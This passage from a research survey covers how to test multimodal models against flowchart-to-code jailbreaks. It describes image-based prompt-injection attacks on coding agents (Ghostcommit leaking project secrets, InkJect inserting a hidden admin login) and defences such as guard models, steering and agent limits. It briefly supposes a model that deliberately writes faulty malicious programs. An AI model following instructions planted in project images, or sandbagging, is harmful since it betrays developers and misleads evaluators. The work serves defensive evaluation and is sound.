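The most useful measure for such a test is the working-program rate, the share of test inputs that end in code that performs the requested function. For a diagram, it is the chance of reading and complying, multiplied by the chance that the resulting code works:

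$$\text{working-program rate} = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{reads}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{reads, complies})$$

The formula assumes that a model which misreads the diagram never produces the requested program by luck or by recognising a familiar task.

An example with invented numbers shows why all three matter:

| | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the logic | 70% | 100% |
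| Complies after reading it | 60% | 30% |
| Code works | 50% | 70% |
| Success judged by compliance (first two rows) | 42% | 30% |
| Working-program rate | 21% | 21% |

Requests made as diagrams and as text produce the same number of working malicious programs. The model refuses diagrams less often, but it makes more mistakes in the code it writes from them. A judge who checks only for compliance would miss those mistakes and conclude that diagrams are more dangerous.

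The working-program rate estimates what an attacker could obtain from this model now, while the compliance rate is better for judging whether safety training carries over to diagrams. If the model in the example became as good at turning diagrams into working code as it is with text, but complied just as often as before, its working-program rate for diagrams would double to 42%. Testers who reported only the working-program rate would miss this risk.

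### A controlled test

To find out where a difference between text and diagrams comes from, a tester can request the same program in four forms:

| Form | What the model receives | What a comparison with the previous form measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The name or purpose of the program | |
| Stepwise text | The steps in ordinary sentences | The effect of describing the program in steps |
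| Transcription | The boxes, arrows and branches of the diagram as text | The effect of the notation |
| Diagram | The same boxes, arrows and branches as a picture | The modality effect |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the image. It requires the transcription and the diagram to have the same wording in every box and the same written instruction, such as "write this program in Python". If the diagram has a title, the transcription must include it.

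In the invented example, if the text column describes the transcription, the modality effect is 12 percentage points for compliance but zero for working programs. A tester should therefore report the effect for both measures.

Each malicious program also needs a harmless match with a similar number of boxes, decisions and loops. The match shows how well the model handles diagrams when it has no reason to refuse. If the model reads and implements both programs equally well, and never refuses the harmless one, then

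$$\frac{\text{working-program rate, malicious}}{\text{working-program rate, harmless}} = P(\text{complies} \mid \text{reads})$$

The other two factors cancel out. In the example, the harmless diagram would produce a working program 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), and dividing 21% by 35% gives the compliance rate of 60%. For text, dividing 21% by 70% gives 30%. So a tester can estimate compliance without asking the model what it saw in the diagram.

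The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the harmless diagrams match the malicious ones. A model may also over-refuse, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If it declined 10% of the harmless diagrams, their working-program rate would be 31.5% and the estimated compliance rate would rise to about 67%. Recording outright refusals separately would reveal this error. It could also help identify a model that accepts malicious requests but deliberately writes faulty programs. Such a model's malicious programs would fail more often than their harmless matches, with no increase in refusals.

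Dual-use programs, such as file encryption with no stated purpose, should form a separate group.

Because each program appears in every form, the tester can compare results program by program. Wu and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two conditions give different results. Suppose a model complies with 42 of 100 diagrams and 30 of their transcriptions. For 21 programs, it complies with both. That leaves 21 programs where it complies only with the diagram and 9 where it complies only with the transcription. If the form made no difference, each of these 30 programs would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

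$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{9} \binom{30}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.04$$

So even a 12-point difference is barely detectable with 100 programs at the usual 5% threshold. With fewer programs, a tester could easily miss it, and detecting small modality effects would require several hundred. Repeating each request several times would make each program's result more precise, but it would not replace a larger variety of programs.

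Testing whether code works requires running it in an isolated environment, as in *CIBER*. The code should have no access to real networks or data. For the harmless programs matched to the malicious ones, the tester can compare the output with known answers, as *Code-Vision* does. For malicious programs, the tester can check whether the code has the specified effect on dummy data. Both tests need inputs that cover every branch, because otherwise a program with two branches swapped could pass.

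The tester should also record what stopped each failed request. For commercial models, *UniSAFE* separates refusals by the surrounding system from refusals by the model. A diagram test needs the same separation because a text check might block the transcription but pass the diagram. The results for the two would then differ even if the model treated them the same way.

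## Images planted in software projects

A coding agent can also receive a harmful image from someone other than its user. Many software projects accept contributions from outsiders, and these can include images. The agent may follow instructions in one of these images while working on a developer's ordinary request.

Planting a malicious image in a software project is indirect prompt injection, and coding agents are especially exposed to it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, traces the problem to the agent's model receiving the developer's request, project files and tool output as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Images join the same sequence. The agent can't ignore all instructions in project files, because documentation legitimately contains them,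 such as installation steps.

Who is at risk depends on who can write a file and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, make this distinction for text on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. A project's maintainers write its README (the introductory page), and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with an account can report a problem or propose changes in a pull request, and the maintainers' agents read those. The distinction also applies to images. Ghostcommit, a demonstration from July 2026, used a pull request and put the project at risk. InkJect, announced the same month, put an image in a public repository and targeted developers whose agents consulted it.

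### Why refusing malicious users does not help

Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users does little here because the user's request is harmless. The model should fulfill that request without including whatever the third party added. To do that, it has to work out who is entitled to give it instructions, which is separate from judging whether an instruction is harmful.

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. An outsider's instruction to a project's agent to skip a security check is an attack, but it is configuration when the project tells its own agent to skip a report. A model that sees only the words may be unable to tell the two apart.

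A planted request can look harmless. For example, a developer might ask for a program that adds up even numbers, while an image planted by an outsider contains an instruction that every program in the project must also print an advertisement. No sensible safety training would make a model refuse to print an advertisement, and printing one is wrong here only because the developer didn't ask for it.

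The possible damage depends on how much the agent can do without asking. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from suggesting the next few words of code to starting maintenance work unprompted. At the lower levels, a developer sees each change before accepting it. From the fourth level up, the agent runs commands, so a planted instruction can affect the developer's machine. At the fifth, people review only the finished result, so a harmful action may happen before anyone checks.

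### Ghostcommit

Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, disclosed Ghostcommit on July 11, 2026, in *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* The attack has two stages, according to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security company NSFOCUS. First, an outsider submits a pull request that includes an image with instructions for a coding agent, and the project accepts it without anyone opening the image. Later, when a developer asks an agent to write a routine module, the agent opens the image, follows the instructions and exposes the project's secrets, such as database credentials and API keys. Software that scans code for leaked secrets did not detect them.

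Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, two AI review tools, missed the image because they read code and documentation but skip images by default. NSFOCUS attributes this to the designers' choice of what to review, not to any inability of the models. Cyber Security News reports in *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* that when the researchers wrote an explicit instruction to leak secrets as plain text in a pull request, both tools flagged it as high severity.

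Ghostcommit is therefore a practical example of a text check missing the contents of an image. It does not show whether the reviewers' models would have been more lenient towards an image, because they never received one. The image version also presented the task differently from the plain-text version, so comparing the two would not have isolated the effect of the image even if the reviewers had opened it.

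The researchers also examined 6,480 recent pull requests in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of those that the projects had merged (accepted into the software), 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. It would be easy to conclude that an outsider's image has a 73% chance of getting in unchecked, but the figure doesn't mean that. An example with invented numbers shows the difference:

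| Source of pull requests | Submitted | Merged | Merged without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own team | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Outsiders | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 80 |

In this example, 80 of the 110 merged pull requests (73%) had no review, but none of those 80 came from an outsider. The survey is good evidence that active projects accept many changes without a proper check. Estimating the risk from Ghostcommit would also require knowing how projects treat changes from outsiders.

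### The same model in different tools

Whether the secrets leaked depended more on the coding tool than on the model, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). Cursor and Antigravity, running Claude Sonnet, followed the image's instructions and exposed the secrets. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model read the instructions and refused, explaining that leaking secrets was inappropriate. NSFOCUS adds that Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with several models, while Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

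Two tools can get different behaviour from the same model because the software around the model, often called a harness, controls most of what the model receives. The harness selects which files to load and which project rules to trust, and it sets the safeguards. The developer's request may be only a small part of the model's input. Malwarebytes does not identify which feature of Claude Code made the difference. Claude Code's built-in instructions might include a warning about project files, or the tool might present those files as less authoritative. Testers could find out by changing one feature at a time while keeping the model and the image the same.

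Sonnet had evidently read the instructions it refused in Claude Code, whereas some models in the flowchart studies gave harmless replies only because they had misread the picture. The results from Cursor and Antigravity show that a model can recognise a harmful instruction in one tool and still carry it out in another. Safety scores from testing a model in a chat window or through a direct connection are therefore a poor guide to how a coding agent built on it will behave.

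NSFOCUS concludes that a tool's security boundaries matter more than its model's training, but this goes a little further than the evidence. In Claude Code, the model declined to leak the secrets, so its judgement protected them, perhaps with help from the tool. A boundary would have kept the secrets out of reach even if the model had tried to leak them. The comparison shows that tools influence a model's judgement, but it does not show how well any boundary would have held.

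Malwarebytes reports the outcomes without saying how many times the researchers ran each combination. The number matters more for refusals than for leaks, since one leak is enough to show that a tool is vulnerable. If an agent leaks secrets with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

The largest leak rate still compatible with n refusals, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this 0.05:

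$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 10 refusals in a row, the true leak rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 100 it could be as high as about 3%. An attacker who plants an image in a busy project may get many attempts, because every developer who uses an agent there can trigger it.

Another Anthropic product did leak secrets, in an attack that used only text. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University obtained credentials from Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests, by putting instructions in a pull request's title. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 on a ten-point severity scale. Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent also leaked credentials, and the attack on Copilot bypassed three layers of protection. Claude Code's refusals therefore aren't evidence about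 related products.

Google paid a $1,337 reward for Guan's findings. GitHub first called the problem a known limitation of its architecture, then reopened the report and paid $500. GitHub has also published plans to narrow access to secrets and restrict outgoing network traffic. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS reports a fix for Ghostcommit from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

### InkJect

DeepKeep (2026), which sells security products for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect on July 1. An attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public repository. When a developer asks a model to build a feature and refers it to that repository, the model reads the image as it works.

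In the one test the announcement describes, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a member login system with administrator credentials that gave an attacker full access to the site's back end. DeepKeep names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible. All four now have successors. DeepKeep says success rates varied between the models but doesn't give the rates, so the claim is hard to assess. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) says DeepKeep informed both companies and reports no reply from either.

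InkJect is closer to a diagram-to-code attack than Ghostcommit is, because the harm lies in the code that the model writes. But the code is not obviously malicious. Login systems are among developers' most common requests, and many have an administrator account, so a malware check on the output could reasonably let this one through. A developer who compared the new code with the original request would have a better chance of noticing, since an information page doesn't need members. DeepKeep says the developer received no indication of the addition, which presumably means that the model didn't mention it, not that the new code was invisible.

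DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, says that models that would refuse a text-based attack complied when the instruction was in an image. That would be a modality effect if the two versions were otherwise the same, but the announcement contains no paired results. The claim is plausible for particular models and images, but as a general rule it conflicts with Azulay and colleagues, who found no consistent advantage for images over matching text.

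The underlying idea is also older than the announcement suggests. The browser maker Brave had already reported that hidden instructions in screenshots could hijack AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, as Willison relates in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. InkJect is new in that the model finds the image in a software project and the harm is done through code.

### How often real attacks occur

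Ghostcommit and InkJect are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Nakibly and Babo have measured the frequency for text. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026 and added archived activity going back to August 2025, about 142.7 million items in total. They searched these for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent receives in full. Two language models filtered the results, and the researchers checked what remained by hand.

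They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, plus four in README files. More than half of the 43 targeted agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review changes or run automated tasks. About one in five named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI. Its hidden text instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose an access token.

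Most of these attacks would probably have failed against a good model. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline on five models, about eight (19%) succeeded against one small, fast model. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. However, these replays left out the coding tool, which made a large difference in Ghostcommit.

These figures can't be applied to images, because the search covered only hidden text and would have missed any attack like Ghostcommit. The search does show that some people are trying to manipulate coding agents in real projects, but not whether any of them use images. The accounts of Ghostcommit and InkJect don't name any real victims.

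### Whether a diagram would change the result

The images in both demonstrations carried written instructions, not program logic in the form of a flowchart. A written instruction can make an agent do something immediately, as in Ghostcommit. A flowchart in a project's documentation normally describes a program that someone wants, so an agent would probably turn its steps into code without carrying them out, and the harm would begin only when someone ran the program. A flowchart is therefore better suited to introducing a fault into the finished software than to stealing secrets during an agent's session.

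A planted diagram might not need to contain instructions for the agent. Jha and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which corrupts the instructions an agent follows, from context poisoning, which corrupts the information it relies on. A plausible code example with a subtle weakness is enough for context poisoning, and a flowchart could be used in the same way.

An outsider could swap the "yes" and "no" labels on a project's flowchart for adding up even numbers. If a developer then asked an agent to implement the flowchart, the agent could read every arrow correctly, follow the request exactly, and write a program that adds up the odd numbers. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none, and a faithful transcription would reproduce the wrong labels. Someone would have to know what the program was for to catch the fault.

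This attack becomes more reliable as models get better at reading diagrams, as do attacks by the user. A model that recognises a familiar exercise might ignore the arrows and return the correct program by accident, but this is less likely when the logic is specific to one project.

Faults of this kind would also be hard to recognise as attacks. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability, so a planted one would hardly stand out. They note that detection methods can't reliably tell a deliberately planted weakness from an outdated practice left in the documentation. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

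Neither demonstration shows how coding agents respond to a planted flowchart, nor do the flowchart studies, in which the user supplied the picture. A direct test could use harmless projects that are identical except for one document, which contains the same faulty logic either as a flowchart or as its transcription. Testers would give agents in several coding tools the same routine task and count how often the fault reached the code and how often the agent warned the developer. The test would also need a version with the correct flowchart, since an agent that misreads diagrams can swap two branches even when the flowchart is correct.

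## Defences and what they cost

No one appears to have published a test of a defence against diagram-to-code attacks that also checked whether the resulting code worked. The closest tests used pictures of typed requests, images of harmful scenes, or harmful flowcharts with requests for prose rather than code. How far their results apply to diagram-to-code attacks depends on which cause of failure a defence removes.

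| Defence | Cause of failure it removes | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model that reads images | A text check never receives the program logic | Pictures of typed requests; harmful flowcharts |
| Transcription of the diagram | A text check never receives the program logic | Accuracy on harmless flowcharts |
| Safety training and steering | Refusal learned from text carries over only partly to images | Harmful scenes and images containing text |
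| Defensive prompt | Refusal learned from text carries over only partly to images | Harmful flowcharts, with replies in prose |
| Check on the generated code | A drawing conceals what the program does | Code requested in text |
| Limits on a coding agent | A wrong decision by the model leads to damage | None with diagrams |

### Guards that read images

A guard model is a classifier, often a language model, that labels a request safe or unsafe before the main model receives it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests to three guards, first as text and then as pictures of the same words. In the picture version, the text field contained only a neutral request to answer the question in the image.

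| Guard | What it reads | Blocked as text | Blocked as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The two text guards also let through all 200 harmless pictures in the test, because the software dropped every image before calling the guards. This gap mattered most with Pixtral 12B, where 60% of the picture requests succeeded without a guard. The guard that reads images cut this to 2%, while the text guards left it at 59% and 61%.

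An operator could easily overlook this gap. With InternVL3-8B as the main model, the system refused 91 of the 100 picture requests when it used a text guard and all 100 when it used an image-reading guard. The text guard blocked none of those 91, which the model refused itself. If the operator later switched to a more compliant model, most of that apparent protection would disappear. Recording whether the guard or the model stopped each request would reveal the problem before the switch.

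Operators can now choose from many guards that read images. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) lists ten, including Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron-3.5-CS. But a guard that reads images may still miss harmful content in diagrams. In the *FC-Attack* tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, putting Llama Guard 3 Vision in front of seven models lowered the average success rate of harmful flowcharts only from 58.6% to 51.7%. JailGuard, which alters an input in several ways and compares the replies, lowered it to 51.4%.

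Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that these detectors judge visual content better than text inside an image. That can't be true of all guards, since GuardReasoner-VL blocked nearly every picture of typed text. The results may differ because of the guards or because of the flowcharts, and nobody seems to have tested the same guard on both flowcharts and typed text. Operators who expect to receive diagrams should therefore include them when testing a guard.

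### Writing the diagram out as text

An operator who already has a good text check can instead transcribe each image and check the transcription together with the user's message, since either can look harmless on its own. *DefenSee* (2025) uses this approach for images in general. GPT-4o describes the main elements of the picture and other software extracts the readable text, so the safety check works mostly on text, where safeguards are more mature.

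Neither a general description nor the extracted words reliably records which arrow leads where. But a list of nodes (the boxes) and edges (the arrows, with their labels) can fully describe a flowchart, though not a mechanical drawing.

*Flowchart2Mermaid* (Deka and Devereux, 2025) presents a web tool that converts images of flowcharts into Mermaid code. The user uploads an image, and a detailed prompt tells a vision-language model which elements to expect and what valid Mermaid looks like. The software then cleans up the model's reply, validates it and displays it as an editable diagram. Deka and Devereux built the tool for people who want to reuse old flowcharts, but a safety check needs the same output.

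They tested five models on 200 flowcharts from FlowVQA, a public collection, and scored the boxes and arrows separately with the F1 measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For arrows, P is the share of transcribed arrows that are in the original and R is the share of the original's arrows that the transcription includes. A perfect transcription scores 1.

| Model | Boxes | Arrows | Text similarity |
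|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.901 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.908 |

The last column scores how similar the transcription's overall meaning is to that of the correct Mermaid source. On this measure, the models rank in the reverse order of their accuracy on arrows. GPT-4o mini had the highest similarity score, and almost all of its output was valid Mermaid, but it often left out branches. An operator therefore can't rely on text similarity or valid syntax to detect a bad transcription. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so the accuracy scores need an independent check.

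Even a small error rate per arrow adds up. If a transcriber reads each arrow correctly 97.6% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect transcription of a chart with 24 arrows is

$$0.976^{24} \approx 0.56$$

Real errors tend to cluster in difficult charts, so the share of perfect transcriptions is probably higher.

Flowcharts from real documents are harder to convert. For *EdgeFlow*, Dou, Hassani and Wei (2026) collected 52 from requirements documents at Huawei, many with scanning noise, crossed lines or unusual symbols. They had Qwen3-VL-32B convert these to Mermaid, with and without an edge map showing the outlines. They then repeated the test on 40 clean charts from FlowVQA.

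| Flowcharts | Input | Boxes (F1) | Arrows (F1) | Complete paths (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Image | 91.7% | 88.9% | – |
| Industrial | Image | 63.8% | 48.9% | 18.3% |
| Industrial | Image and edge map | 81.2% | 65.9% | 29.4% |

A path is a route from the start of the chart to an end, and a single wrong box makes the whole path count as wrong. One wrong character in a label counted as an error, but a safety check could tolerate a misspelling, so these figures overstate the problem for security. A missing branch is more serious, and the model did worse on arrows than on boxes. The edge map's benefit may be slightly exaggerated because Dou and colleagues chose its settings on the same 52 flowcharts.

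Models miss arrows partly because they rely too much on the words and the positions of the boxes, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). A model transcribing a diagram may therefore report a plausible arrow instead of the one drawn. In *Arrow-Guided VLM*, Omasa, Koshihara and Morishige (2025) addressed this by detecting the ends of each arrow with separate software and listing the connections in the prompt. Correct answers about which step comes next rose from 25 to 30 out of 30. The test was small, and some errors remained at boxes with several incoming arrows, which are common in programs with loops.

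### What a wrong branch does to the check

Suppose an operator forbids programs that add up even numbers, as a harmless stand-in for a real policy. A user sends the even-numbers flowchart, and the transcriber swaps the "yes" and "no" labels at the diamond. So the check receives a description of a program that adds up odd numbers, and approves it. The coding model then reads the original drawing correctly and writes the forbidden program.

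This transcription gets all six boxes and five of the seven arrows right, for an arrow score of 5/7, or 0.71. If the scoring ignored the labels and compared only which boxes are connected, the score would be 1. The same mistake can also turn an honest user's flowchart for adding odd numbers into a forbidden one.

The operator can close this gap by giving the coding model only the approved transcription, without the image. The model would then write the approved program, which adds up odd numbers and is useless to someone who wanted the other one. However, every transcription error would also end up in honest users' code. Users could correct these errors if they saw the transcription first, as they do in Flowchart2Mermaid, but the operator would need to rerun the check on the corrected version.

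Even with an accurate transcription, the check must still recognise harm in plainly worded steps, and tests can overstate how well such a system works. ECSO is a defence in which the model captions the image and writes a new answer without it. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave ECSO the plain request behind a disguised attack, it lowered the success rate by 8 to 38 percentage points. With only the disguised attack, which is all a real system would receive, ECSO made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. The same mistake would be easy to make with diagrams, because testers usually have the clean Mermaid source for the pictures. They should instead test the check on the transcription that the system's own software produces.

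### Training and steering the model

A model can still refuse a request that has passed every input check, and several defences try to make refusal work as well for images as for text. The most direct is safety training on images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* describes VLGuard, which fine-tunes a vision-language model on a filtered safety dataset. Shayegani and colleagues' results with marking requests suggest that such training can work. Training for diagrams would need malicious and harmless flowcharts that look alike, since otherwise a model might learn to refuse all flowcharts.

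Steering avoids the need for such a collection. D'Incà and colleagues turned their finding that text-based refusal directions also work on images into a defence called MARS. It applies the same correction with randomly coloured images to the model's internal vector h, and then measures how far the corrected vector h_c points along the refusal direction d, which has length 1:

$$s = \max(0,\; h_c \cdot d)\, d, \qquad \bar h = h + \alpha s$$

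If h_c points away from refusal, s is zero and the model runs as normal. If it points towards refusal, MARS pushes the vector further in that direction. The factor α limits the push to the distance between h_c and the nearer of two reference points, the average vectors for accepted and refused text requests. This keeps the vector within a range that the model handles normally. MARS steers only the first token of the reply, which largely determines what follows.

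D'Incà and colleagues measured how often five models refused to caption unsafe and safe images. They also ran MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, to see whether the models remained useful.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
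| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Qwen3.5 refused the fewest safe images but lost more than 12 points on MMMU, while the other four models lost none. Refusals of safe captions therefore don't fully measure how much a defence degrades a model.

MARS also worked on HADES, which pairs harmful images containing text with unsafe instructions. Refusal rates rose from 16.7–65.3% to 59.2–99.5%. Those images are closer to flowcharts, but the written instructions were unsafe. A flowchart of plain steps beside a neutral request may not make the model lean towards refusal, and MARS would then have nothing to strengthen. MARS also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so customers who use a closed model over the internet can't add it themselves.

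### A defensive prompt

AdaShield is much easier to deploy because it only adds a safety instruction to the user's text. It has a fixed version and an adaptive one, in which a second language model rewrites the instruction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested both versions against their flowcharts, so their results are the most relevant evidence for any defence. The fixed version lowered the average attack success rate from 58.6% to 6.9%, and the adaptive version to 1.7%.

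To measure the cost, they gave the models MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary tasks with images:

| Model | Attack success, without → with adaptive AdaShield | MM-Vet score, without → with adaptive AdaShield |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4% → 0% | 64.8 → 63.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% → 0% | 58.0 → 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 0% | 71.0 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% → 6% | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% → 2% | 53.1 → 36.7 |
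| LLaVA-NeXT | 92% → 0% | 38.8 → 36.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 94% → 4% | 64.2 → 59.9 |

The defence looks worthwhile for LLaVA-NeXT, where it stopped nearly every attack and lowered the score by about two points. It lowered GPT-4o mini's score by nine points, although the attack rarely worked on that model even without the defence. The fixed version usually lowered scores more, and reduced InternVL-2.5's to 31.9.

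These results might not hold for diagrams of malicious code. The flowcharts included the harmful request as well as the steps, which gave the prompted model something explicit to recognise. An untitled program diagram would give it less to recognise. The tests also used the original attack without adapting it to get around the new prompt, and all seven models are now old.

### Checking the code

A check on the generated code works the same way whether the input was a diagram or text, and it isn't exposed to errors in reading the drawing, such as swapping "yes" and "no".

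Static analysis examines a program without running it. It breaks the code into statements and traces where data comes from and where it goes. For the even-numbers program, it would find a list, a condition and a sum, with no access to files or the network. In another program, it might find that stored passwords flow into a network connection, which deserves a closer look. Static analysis works less well when a program decides what to do or builds its instructions at run time.

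In isolated execution, a tester runs the program in a sandbox with dummy data and records the files it opens and the connections it attempts. This shows only what the program does on the branches that the test reaches. With the list 4, 8, for example, the even-numbers program never takes the "no" branch. Static analysis complements isolated execution because it can find branches that a test run misses.

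A language model can also review the code, but the low refusal rates for translation requests in RMCBench suggest that it may not be strict enough. Ba and colleagues suspect that simple filters for forbidden constructs may miss equivalent programs. This is a concern with flowcharts because the model writes its own version of the program.

None of these methods can settle dual-use cases by function alone. Bayes' rule explains why:

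$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The left side is the odds that a flagged program is malicious. The first ratio on the right measures how well the check separates malicious programs from benign ones, and the second is the odds before the check ran. If a backup tool and ransomware contain the same encryption code, the check must treat that code the same way in both, so the first ratio is 1 and a flag provides no information about the user's purpose.

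A more accurate analyser wouldn't help without information from outside the code. A model could still write the encryption program so that it asks for confirmation and saves a recovery key. People who want backups would welcome both features, but an extortionist could remove them, so this only makes misuse slightly harder.

### How many harmless requests get refused

Over-refusal can be a large cost even when a check seems accurate, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 diagram requests, of which 10 are malicious, and a check flags 90% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

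| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged requests, about 4%, are malicious. If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away 22 honest users for each attacker. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the check could flag at most about one in 1,110 harmless requests.

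The 2% in this example isn't pessimistic, since the five models refused between 0.6% and 10.3% of safe images with MARS. Defences wrongly flag harmless requests far more often when the requests resemble harmful ones. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports a test of six guards on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which one part might look unsafe by itself. Even the best guard flagged 42.5% of them. Security teams draw malware to explain or detect it, and guards could well flag their diagrams too.

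A defence can reach a perfect safety score by refusing everything. In one set of tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the configuration with the best safety results on Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests. An attack success rate therefore means little without the refusal rate on matched harmless diagrams.

Combining checks can help, depending on how the operator does it. Take two checks with the rates from the example and assume that their errors are independent:

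| Rule | Malicious requests stopped (of 10) | Harmless requests stopped (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 200 |
| Stop if either check flags | 9.9 | 396 |
| Stop only if both checks flag | 8.1 | 4 |

The rule that requires both flags stops slightly fewer attacks but blocks almost no honest users. It would suit a check on the transcription combined with a check on the code, because a misread arrow affects only the first. However, both checks might flag the same legitimate encryption tool, so their errors wouldn't be fully independent and the real results would be worse. Instead of refusing flagged requests, the service could ask what the program is for or have a person review it, which may be acceptable for 209 requests even if refusing them all is not.

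### Limits around a coding agent

When an outsider plants an image in a project, the most dependable defences limit what the agent can do. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement, and they list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research problem.

Operators can already set some limits. A project that accepts outside contributions can give its agent less autonomy and supervise it more closely. An agent writing a routine module doesn't need the production database password, and if the password isn't in its workspace, an image like the one in Ghostcommit can't make the agent leak it. When a task requires credentials, limiting them to one service and a short lifetime reduces the damage if they are stolen. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections makes stolen data harder to send. These limits take effort to set up,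 and agents will sometimes stop because they lack access they need.

Code review should include images, since the tools in the Ghostcommit tests skipped them by default. A project could have a review tool open every new image, or require a person to approve images from outsiders. But an instruction planted in an image can target any review tool that reads it, so the tool shouldn't have access to secrets either.

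Projects should also treat their own files as untrusted when outsiders can change them. The software around the model can label each file with its origin, but the model receives everything as one sequence and may ignore the label. Labels and permissions would do little against a flowchart with swapped branches, because the agent only writes code it has permission to write. An ordinary software test would work better. If a test expects the list 3, 4, 8 to produce 12, a program that returns 3 fails, provided the expected answer didn't come from the altered flowchart.

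Agents also seem to refuse less reliably than the same models do without tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models harmful requests with images from three benchmarks. They tested each model with and without four tools, which could label an image, zoom in, extract text or run Python code on it. All eleven refused less often with tools on every benchmark.

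| Result | Failure to refuse, without → with tools | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo on HoliSafe (largest increase) | 24.9% → 42.0% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on VLSBench | 8.7% → 13.7% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, average of three benchmarks | 14.6% → 16.8% | 15% |

The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms. Gemini 3 Flash Agentic Vision, a commercial system with built-in image tools, had a larger increase, from 33.1% to 48.2%. The researchers' own set-up therefore doesn't explain the effect.

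Takehi and colleagues think the harmful request gets lost among the tool results. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls increased, although difficult requests may also lead to more calls. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The tools' output seemed to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

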